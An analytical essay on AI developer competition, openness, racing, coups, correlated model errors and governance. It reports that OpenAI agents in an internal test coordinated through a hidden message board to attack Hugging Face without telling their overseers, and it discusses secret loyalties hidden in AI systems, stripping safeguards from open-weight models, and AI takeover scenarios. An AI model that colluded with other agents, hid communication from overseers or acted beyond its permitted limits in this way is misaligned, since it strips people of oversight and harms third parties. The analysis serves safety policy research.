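| Testing models before release | Weakest | One untested model can do the damage |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Weakest | Thieves need only one capable model |

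Donors can pay for the invention of a method, but they can't make a reckless developer use it.

Hirshleifer found that people fall furthest short of the ideal contribution when only the best effort counts, presumably because everyone can wait for someone else to make that effort. This is a good argument for donors to fund fundamental safety research. The shortfall is smaller when the weakest effort determines the result, since anyone who slacks also spoils the result for themselves.

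This is little comfort if one participant hardly cares about the result. Varian shows that when only the weakest effort counts, reliability depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to the burden of effort. If that burden varies between participants, each newcomer might find effort unusually burdensome, so larger groups tend to be less reliable. (The opposite is true when total effort counts, because a newcomer might find effort unusually easy.) More developers can therefore mean more danger even if nobody is racing. But this happens because developers differ, and adding identical ones would make no difference in Varian's model.

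### Reckless and malicious developers

A reckless developer may take more care if safety researchers produce methods that use little computing power and need no specialist staff. Courts could help too. For goods that depend on the weakest effort, Varian favours a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls below it pays for the damage to others. If one party had to pay for every failure, the others could expect full compensation and would have no reason to be careful.

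None of this is likely to work on a malicious developer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Research on making AI do what its owner wants could therefore help such a developer.

Governments can be malicious developers too. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic says his main worry is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States has, which it might use to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Amodei's argument favours American AI companies, including his own, but solving alignment would do little about this danger. AI Impacts (2016) similarly treats the technical problem of controlling superintelligent AI as a matter of best effort, and keeping governments from seizing its benefits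 for themselves as a matter of mutual restraint, like the non-use of nuclear weapons.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also do great harm while meaning well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, whatever the others think. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few could do little harm. In such a group the most optimistic member decides. If each of *n* members has an independent chance *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them does is

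P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 percent, P is about 5 percent for five developers and 40 percent for fifty. Five developers that each face ten such decisions together run the same risk as fifty that each face one.

The chance of a mistake may be much higher than 1 percent. In the paper's model, each actor estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each actor has a 16 percent chance of thinking it beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

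An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without consulting anyone, by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one example, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of four actors should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. The actors could also hold a majority vote. If five actors each have an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 1 in 100,000.

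Real developers' judgements are correlated, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff, and this makes the curse milder. If fifty developers fell into five groups whose members always agreed, the chance of a wrong decision would be 5 percent instead of 40 percent, and if all fifty always agreed, it would be 1 percent. But correlation also makes voting less useful. A vote among developers who always agree would still be wrong 1 percent of the time, a thousand times as often as the vote among five independent actors. And if the developers are all too optimistic, 1 percent is an underestimate.

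Developers probably share some optimism, because people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it. A vote among developers would therefore leave out many sceptics. Bostrom and colleagues note this problem for votes in general and consider including everyone the decision affects.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that people who defied the majority have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be more memorable than the failures. A blog post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, sides with the objection. The case for deferring to others is strongest when a mistake is permanent. Wrongly releasing a model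 may be permanent, but a developer that wrongly holds one back can still release it next year.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep and share them. One developer's release therefore overrides every other developer's decision to keep a similar model closed.

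Open-weight models have substantial benefits. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and that some interpretability and alignment research requires direct access to a model's parameters. Organisations can also run the model on their own computers, which keeps sensitive data private, or adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. Customers gain from competition too, since OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper rivals from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that customers can host and modify themselves, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Z.ai, which helped write the framework, has a commercial interest in open release, but even Amodei, whose company competes with these models, opposes banning them and calls those without dangerous capabilities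 "a public good".

The main risk is misuse. People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, and they sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting it for an innocent purpose. The developer can't see this happening or force anyone to install a fix. Few people have the skill to modify a large model, but only one team has to succeed, because it can publish the altered version for everyone else.

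Models with their safeguards removed are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as such in July 2026. This shows that removal is common, but not how much harm results. Many of these models may be too weak to be dangerous, and some users only want a model that will write violent fiction. The most capable ones also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

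In early 2026, *Beyond the Binary* found that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of models available so far, but much weaker evidence about future ones. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government institutes now consider a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible concern.

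#### Can developers make open weights safer?

A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted malicious retraining ten times as well as defences that developers added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Users can still give the model the missing information. In 2025 OpenAI retrained its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, for harmful uses before releasing them, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. That is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. Still, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that no existing method gives reliable assurance.

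Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders a head start and lets the developer cancel the release of the weights. But it works only if the developer is willing to cancel, and a rival with a similar model may not wait.

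Many analysts judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But under this standard, one reckless release makes it easier for every other developer to justify a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each of ten successive releases raises the danger by 10 percent over the one before, the danger ends up about 2.6 times as high, even though no single release seemed important.

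#### Openness and the race

Nick Bostrom examined openness more broadly in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017). He thought its short-term effects were mostly good. For the long term, he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, but was more doubtful about sharing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities. Sharing those could leave the leading developers more closely matched when advanced AI arrives, giving them less room to take precautions. But he also thought openness would make it less likely that a small group kept AI's benefits for itself.

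In Gan's model, by contrast, complete and immediate publication ends the race because nobody can get ahead. Bostrom's worry also only partly fits today's open-weight releases. Most of the companies that publish their best models' weights are behind the frontier, so their releases probably help other followers more than they help anyone catch the leaders. But these releases also push down the leaders' prices, which could make the leaders hurry to release something better. People who fear the power of a few companies more than they fear misuse will also weigh open releases differently, and Tse and colleagues count the spread of that power as a benefit in itself.

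### Defences that work whoever built the AI

Some safety work protects the public without help from developers. When a hospital fixes a flaw in its software, no attacker can use that flaw, whichever AI they have. In the example with five developers, removing all risk from the four careful ones lowered the total from 23 to 20 percent. Defences that stopped one in seven catastrophes, whichever developer caused them, would also lower it to 20 percent, and defences that stopped three in ten would lower it to 16 percent.

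Defensive work is therefore a promising offset for a company whose research might reach reckless developers. How much harm it can prevent depends on the type of danger.

#### Software flaws

AI can already find software flaws that nobody knew about. Bengio and colleagues describe how Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a repair and they install it. One good programmer can write the repair for everyone, but a single machine without it may leave a whole network exposed.

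A calculation with invented numbers shows why the pace of repair matters. Suppose a closed model finds 6,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its maintainers can repair 600 a month. Attackers can find the same flaws once an open-weight model is equally good at hacking. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a government estimate that this takes four to seven months. After four months 3,600 flaws would still be open, and after seven months 1,800. Doubling the rate of repair would leave 1,200 after four months and none after seven. Finding more flaws would only lengthen the queue, unless the new ones were more urgent. A donor might therefore do more good by paying for maintainers than for another tool that finds flaws, particularly as attackers could use the tool too.

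Varian's model of attack and defence suggests that such spending helps defenders only if it lowers their costs by a larger proportion than attackers' costs. In the model, each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If effort is cheaper for the defender relative to the stakes, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter it. If effort is cheaper for the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacks continue anyway. AI that halved both sides' costs would therefore not change who has the advantage. Defenders' costs could fall further than attackers' if, for example, defenders get the best models first or can see the source code.

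#### Biological threats

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and find out who is buying. This helps against anyone who needs to order DNA, including someone using an AI model that has no safeguards. But the protection depends on the least careful supplier. If nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who picks one at random will fail nine times in ten, while an attacker who knows which supplier doesn't screen will succeed every time. Because the last few suppliers matter most, a law that covers all of them protects far more than voluntary screening by most.

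Screening also can't catch everything, so Bengio and colleagues list measures for later stages of an attack, such as early detection networks, contact tracing and vaccine stockpiles. These would also help in natural epidemics, so they are worth funding even if AI adds little to the danger. However, one study they cite suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A software patch can reach millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute.

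#### Who pays for defence?

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that society underinvests in preparing for failures because the benefits are spread widely while a few organisations bear the costs. Some of the sums are small. Bengio and colleagues mention a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience to AI is only one of the causes that money will support. There is little evidence yet on how well most of these measures work against AI-enabled threats, so extra money should pay for trials as well as equipment.

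Repairs and screening protect against routes of attack that defenders have thought of. They would do less against an AI that had escaped control and could find new routes faster than people could close them. They would also do little for people whose own government turned AI against them, since that government could order the network operators and laboratories to cooperate.

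## What protection does having several developers give?

A government or company that turned its AI against the public would meet less resistance if nobody else had comparable AI. This is the main argument for having several developers. Rivals might also expose one another's failures, try different technical approaches, and make it less likely that one flaw affects every system. But having more developers can also speed up the race and create more chances for a reckless decision.

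### Seizing power with AI

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep ministries running. Some have failed because too many of these people refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, and allow a very small group or a single person to take power.

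A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. A second developer does little to prevent this, because the leader can buy such systems from whichever company will supply them. Laws on what government AI may do, and on who can change its instructions, matter more here.

The head of an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into its products. Military robots might pass every security test and later take part in a coup. A rival company has the skill to find such a loyalty and a commercial reason to publicise it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 2 percent chance of hiding a loyalty in its robots. An army with one supplier then has a 2 percent chance of being wholly compromised. If three suppliers each provide a third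 of the robots and act independently, the chance that all three are compromised is less than 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is rises to nearly 6 percent. Splitting the order is therefore safer only if the robots from two uncompromised suppliers could stop those from the third.

Senior people in a company or government could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for cyberattacks, weapons design, planning and persuasion. A second capable developer blocks this step more directly than any other, because the group no longer has exclusive access. But the second developer has to be close behind. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster, three months at that speed would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. A follower who got the same speed-up three months later could be far behind at the critical moment.

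The second developer must also be willing to resist a coup. Two companies that obey the same government, or whose heads join the same plot, offer little more protection than one. Every additional developer also has leaders who might attempt a coup themselves, so having more developers probably means more attempts, each less likely to succeed.

### Do rivals expose each other's failures?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one merged project with several. They expect rivals to scrutinise one another's systems, and to publish safety research in order to look more responsible than the competition. They call this a "race to the top", and say it is unclear whether it would outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

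In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for misaligned behaviour and published the results. Both companies had agreed to the tests, so they are only limited evidence about whether a company could expose a rival that had something to hide. A company also has less reason to publicise a fault that its own models share, since the news would alarm its customers.

The bigger limitation is that rivals can't see models that a company uses only internally, where a secret loyalty or a loss of control might first appear. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had done. OpenAI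 would probably have been more reluctant to give a competitor such access, to protect its trade secrets. Independent auditors could do the same work at a single merged project, if it let them in.

### Trying different approaches

Several developers can also try different solutions to the same safety problem. Suppose three approaches to alignment each have an independent 30 percent chance of working. If three developers each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent. The public gets the full benefit only if the other developers learn of the successful method in time and adopt it.

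A single project could run three teams and get the same odds with less duplicated work, but one manager with a mistaken theory could close two of the teams. Nobody has that power over separate companies, though they may still make the same choice because they follow the same research and sell to the same customers. If three companies all choose the most promising approach, the odds return to 30 percent.

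### Do different models fail differently?

If every hospital used the same AI, one flaw could harm patients in all of them. Buying from different companies should reduce this danger if their models fail on different occasions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 mostly open-weight models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

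Such similarity makes one company's model less useful for checking another's. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. They also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if each employer had picked applicants at random. Part of that gap is harmless, since good employers would also agree about unsuitable applicants.

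The comparison with random choice also exaggerates the problem in the multiple-choice tests, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who get the capital of Australia wrong usually say Sydney, even when they answer independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both sets of answers with a statistical model that allows for this and for differences in how hard the questions are. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

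But this correction can also hide real similarity. If all the models in a study share a blind spot, the method counts the questions they miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data how much of the agreement comes from the questions and how much from the models.

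Safety depends most on how often the systems fail together, whatever the reason. Suppose two models each miss a tenth of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 1 percent of dangerous requests get past both. Now suppose all their misses fall among the hardest fifth of requests, where each model independently misses half. Each still misses a tenth overall, but 5 percent get past both. Jo and colleagues' method would find no excess similarity here, even though the second model is a much poorer backup than in the first case.

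#### How many independent opinions?

One way to express this is the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of systems and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand agents from one developer therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent checks.

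| Average correlation | 3 systems | 10 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Once the correlation is substantial, reducing it helps much more than adding systems.

Models from different companies may not be much more independent than copies of a single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At a correlation of 0.78, the three would be worth 1.2 independent forecasters. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. If nobody could have foreseen an election upset, three excellent and independent forecasters would all miss it in the same direction. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

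In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether groups of more varied models reach fewer wrong majority answers. They took 38 models from 20 providers and compressed pairs of their answers to open-ended prompts. Answers with a similar structure compress better together, so the compressed size measures how differently two models write. They then formed groups of five models that voted on unrelated test questions. The most varied groups reached a wrong majority answer on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other groups of equal ability.

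That is about a tenth fewer errors, which is useful but far less than the reduction if the models' errors were independent. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because today's models offer so little variety. Their tests were questions with fixed answers, so the results don't show whether models would also share hidden goals or fail together as agents.

#### Why rivals' models are alike

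Frontier developers train on much of the same public internet text, use the same basic architecture (the transformer), and adjust their models with similar kinds of human feedback. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. Rival models may therefore be becoming more alike as they improve.

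Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, copies flaws directly. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It also reports that users have retrained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It proposes measuring the variety in a group of models by how many different attacks it would take to break most of them, so ten models that all fall to the same attack would score no higher than one.

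Shared suppliers can reduce variety even where the models differ. If several developers rent the same data centre or buy the same chips, one security flaw could let a thief into all their systems.

### One merged project or several?

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In a note, Hadshar and Davidson consider what would change if Western AGI development were a single project like that.

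Merging the Western companies into one project would end the race between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the companies without a merger. The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could lengthen the West's lead, which would leave more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project would also be hard to pause if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

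Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably intensify the race with China, but they admit they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to respond. China's shortage of AI chips makes that somewhat more plausible, though its developers have stayed close to the leaders despite it. A merged project might also be slower because of bureaucracy and less innovation, which would be an advantage to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

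A single project has fewer systems to secure and better access to government help, but it is also a more attractive target, and spies might start attacking it earlier. If three companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 percent. Merging them would make theft less likely if the merged project's risk was below 27 percent. But its model might be more advanced than any of the three, so a theft could do more damage.

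The case against merging developers into one project is clearest when it comes to power. Nobody outside the project would have comparable AI, and no competitor would force it to sell its best systems widely or cheaply. The project would also work more closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Rules could require it to sell access and accept oversight, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold. Without rivals, the project could change its policy and stop serving customers without losing them to another company.

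A merged project could let all the best safety researchers study the strongest model and share everything they learn. It would not have to race other Western developers to launch. But it would lose the commercial reward for safer products and the incentive to publish. A mistaken view of what safety requires could also spread through the whole project, with no competitor to show that it was wrong.

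Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though they stress how uncertain they are. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Suppose, with invented figures, that merging would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 8 percent, merging lowers it by 1.6 points, which is less than the 3 points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the takeover risk is 40 percent, merging lowers it by 8 points, which outweighs the added risk. The two effects balance at 15 percent, so people who agree about the risk of dictatorship can still reach different conclusions about merging if their estimates of the takeover risk differ.

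They also think that the quality of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. For example, a central project could do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. Private companies would then adapt the model and compete to sell their versions. Buyers would still have some choice, but every version would share the original model's flaws.

### The case for an international project

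A national project to build superintelligence might provoke the war it was meant to prevent. Most calls for such a project are based on the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if so, a rival state has good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. They also argue that losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing to an enemy, and that even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the system would have more power at home than democratic checks could restrain. They therefore favour international cooperation that includes China, and others have proposed a single international project.

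The argument is persuasive for people who accept the assumption. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project's membership and voting rules would then decide who has a say in how the world is run. An international project would give more countries a say, and if it included every serious competitor, it could slow down without anyone overtaking it.

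Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. Forethought has discussed Intelsat, the US-led organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together, as one model. Intelsat treated satellites as commercial infrastructure, which governments may find easier to share than a weapon.

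A treaty might come too late, because AI might automate its own research long before governments agreed. With more member countries, more people could also leak the model. The country that hosts the computers might ignore the other members' votes once the system was powerful enough. Giving several members physical control over parts of the project, so that none could run it alone, might reduce that danger. A coalition without China would be easier to form but would keep the most important race going.

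### When many advanced systems interact

The case above for having several developers depends on their AI systems restraining one another. The systems might instead fight, cooperate against people, or take over so many decisions that people no longer have much influence.

#### Conflict

If two states each had advanced AI, one might attack because it feared that the other was about to become unbeatable. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views of this danger. James Fearon argues that AI would not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy every enemy weapon at the first attempt, without being able to rehearse, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around and keep its command systems off any network. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe,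 so a government that wrongly thought its rival was close to a perfect first strike might still attack.

Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear deterrence offers little protection against such groups, and more developers would probably mean more sources of dangerous AI.

#### Collusion

Advanced AIs with different goals might prefer a bargain to a damaging fight, and the bargain might exclude people. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI agents can cooperate without permission. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult test. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another through a hidden message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Investigators found that only a handful had considered alerting OpenAI,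 and none did.

All of these agents came from one developer, so the case is better evidence of the danger of relying on near-copies than of how rivals' systems would behave together. It supports using a monitor from a different developer, which is less likely to share the agents' goals. Engineers could also prevent that monitor from exchanging private messages with the agents. The research on correlated errors suggests that such a monitor would still miss some of the same things. Companies could measure this by planting known misconduct and counting how often both the agents' own developer and the outside monitor overlook it.

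#### Pushing people out

People could also lose control without a plot or attack. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme and perhaps unlikely scenario in which AI and robots do nearly all useful work. Governments and wealthy people have needed the public as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is one reason they have accepted democracy and paid for schools. If they no longer needed the public, they would have less reason to do either. People might also stop learning difficult skills that AI had made unprofitable, which would make them even easier to replace.

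Carvalho considers competition policy a critical remedy, and competition can stop a few AI companies from controlling the world economy. But by Carvalho's own account, the public would lose bargaining power and human skills would decline however well the leading companies can keep competitors out. Competition might even speed up both changes, because cheaper AI replaces workers sooner and a firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

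Hadshar and Davidson partly answer this by arguing that competition also gives ordinary people access to powerful AI, which they could use to start businesses, check official claims or organise politically. This would help them defend their interests, but it wouldn't make employers or governments need them. Carvalho therefore also calls for changes to political institutions, which would be necessary however many developers there were.

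### Number, equality and difference

Industries with several developers can be very different from one another. If three companies each have a third of the computing power, the effective number of developers is three. If one has 90 percent and the others have 5 percent each, the effective number is only 1.2. In either case, the companies might use independent methods or train on the outputs of the same model.

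| Hypothetical industry | Pressure to race | Concentration of power | Exposure to one flaw | Chances for a reckless decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal developers, different methods | High | Low | Low | Few |
| Three equal developers, near-copies of one model | High | Low | High | Few |
| One giant and two small developers | Low | High | High | Few |
| One giant and fifty small developers | Low | High | High | Many |

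The number of developers mainly affects how many people can make a reckless decision. Equality between developers affects whether one group can dominate the rest, but it also makes a race closer. Differences between their systems affect whether the systems fail together. Of the three, only these differences give protection without obviously adding to the pressure to race.

A policy that makes developers more equal can also give their models the same flaws. Hadshar and Davidson suggest keeping the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. But if the rivals built their next products on those weights, they would also inherit the leader's flaws, including any secret loyalty it had put in the weights.

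## Can rival developers hold back together?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why firms that would all rather slow down might keep racing. In a later paper, Fudenberg and Koh ask when such firms could slow down without a government forcing them to.

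### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below full speed and outside either firm's control. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike only while the more advanced firm is beyond the level that safety has reached. The danger lasts until safety catches up, even if both firms pause.

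A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The results are easiest to follow if the hazard λ is the same no matter how far capabilities are ahead of safety.

If both firms pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) without danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. Racing is worth more to them when

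λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

No agreement to pace can then last, because either firm can secure at least the value of racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that one firm is ahead and its rival will race regardless. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead, but its profits grow more slowly. That is worthwhile when

λ > (1 − g)α

Above this limit, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two limits, pacing and perpetual racing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

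For example, suppose that a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 4 percent and lowers its rival's by 3 percent.

| Speed of safety, as a share of full speed | Pacing can't last if the hazard is below | Perpetual racing can't last if the hazard is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% a month | 3.2% a month |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes developers speed up, but those developers are already racing for a prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress can change whether firms race at all, so safety research might have a benefit that the earlier estimates of an offset leave out. However, they find that if the hazard grows steadily with the distance from safety, firms may still race even when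 safety advances at almost full speed.

The firms also have to start pausing before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. Suppose that safety moves at half of full speed, the hazard is 1 percent a month, and firms discount future profits by 2 percent a month. For two level firms, pausing until safety catches up is better than racing only if they are less than about 11.5 months of full-speed progress ahead of safety. If they are further ahead, they race, because they would otherwise have to wait more than 23 months, during which their profits would not grow and the danger would not ease.

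### When rivals hide their progress

Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a system and deploying it, to represent the unreleased models that companies keep in-house. The rival can't see the system during this lag, so a firm that has promised to pace can race unnoticed. If safety moves at half speed and the lag is four months, the firm that cheats is two months ahead when its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

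With the same figures as before, their formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can last:

| Hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.4% a month | Pacing can't last at any lag |
| 0.6% | 4.5 months |
| 0.8% | 14 months |
| 1% | 24 months |
| 2% or more | Any |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research.

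Their model may understate the case for this because it assumes that a system does no harm before deployment, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before they were deployed.

### When do competing firms stop?

*Racing to Ruin*, the July paper, instead assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and that the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, as if a disaster would occur at some unknown level of capability. A firm keeps going as long as the percentage increase in its profits from a little more progress is greater than the chance that this progress causes a disaster.

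Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 0.5 percent a month and doubles every year. A month's progress raises a firm's profits by 1 percent if its rival has made no progress, and by 2 percent if the two are level. A firm without serious competition would stop after one year, when the chance of disaster reaches 1 percent a month. Two rivals who can see each other's decisions would stop between one and two years. Neither would continue past two years, because each firm knows that if it stops then, its rival will see this and want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning works for more than two firms, so having more developers doesn't by itself prevent them from stopping.

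The result depends on each firm learning quickly and reliably that its rival has stopped. If firms learn this too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops. If they learn it faster, both stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

Distrust is a worse obstacle, since each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative example, if one unit of time is a year, racing has a 63 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. Suppose that firms take two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race until disaster strikes. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together or race forever. At 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. Firms need so little trust in this example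 only because the danger is so extreme.

When trust is low, better monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop. If each firm sees an 8 percent chance that the other can be trusted, and detection takes 30 months, they can still agree to stop on the same day. If detection takes 12 months, the agreement collapses because each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. A firm is willing to stop first only if detection takes less than about seven months.

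These results also assume that stopping ends the danger. If existing systems remain dangerous, a firm considers how much danger further progress would add. A severe but constant danger then doesn't stop the race, and a higher constant danger can even prolong it, because firms have less of a future to protect.

### How many developers have to agree?

With perfect information, the number of developers may not matter, but real agreements depend on trust and inspection. Suppose each developer has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word. In a group of three, the chance that both of a developer's rivals will comply is 81 percent. In a group of twelve, the chance that all eleven rivals will comply is only 31 percent. If every developer inspected every other, three developers would need 6 inspections and twelve would need 132. A shared inspector would reduce these numbers to 3 and 12,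 but would still need access to every developer.

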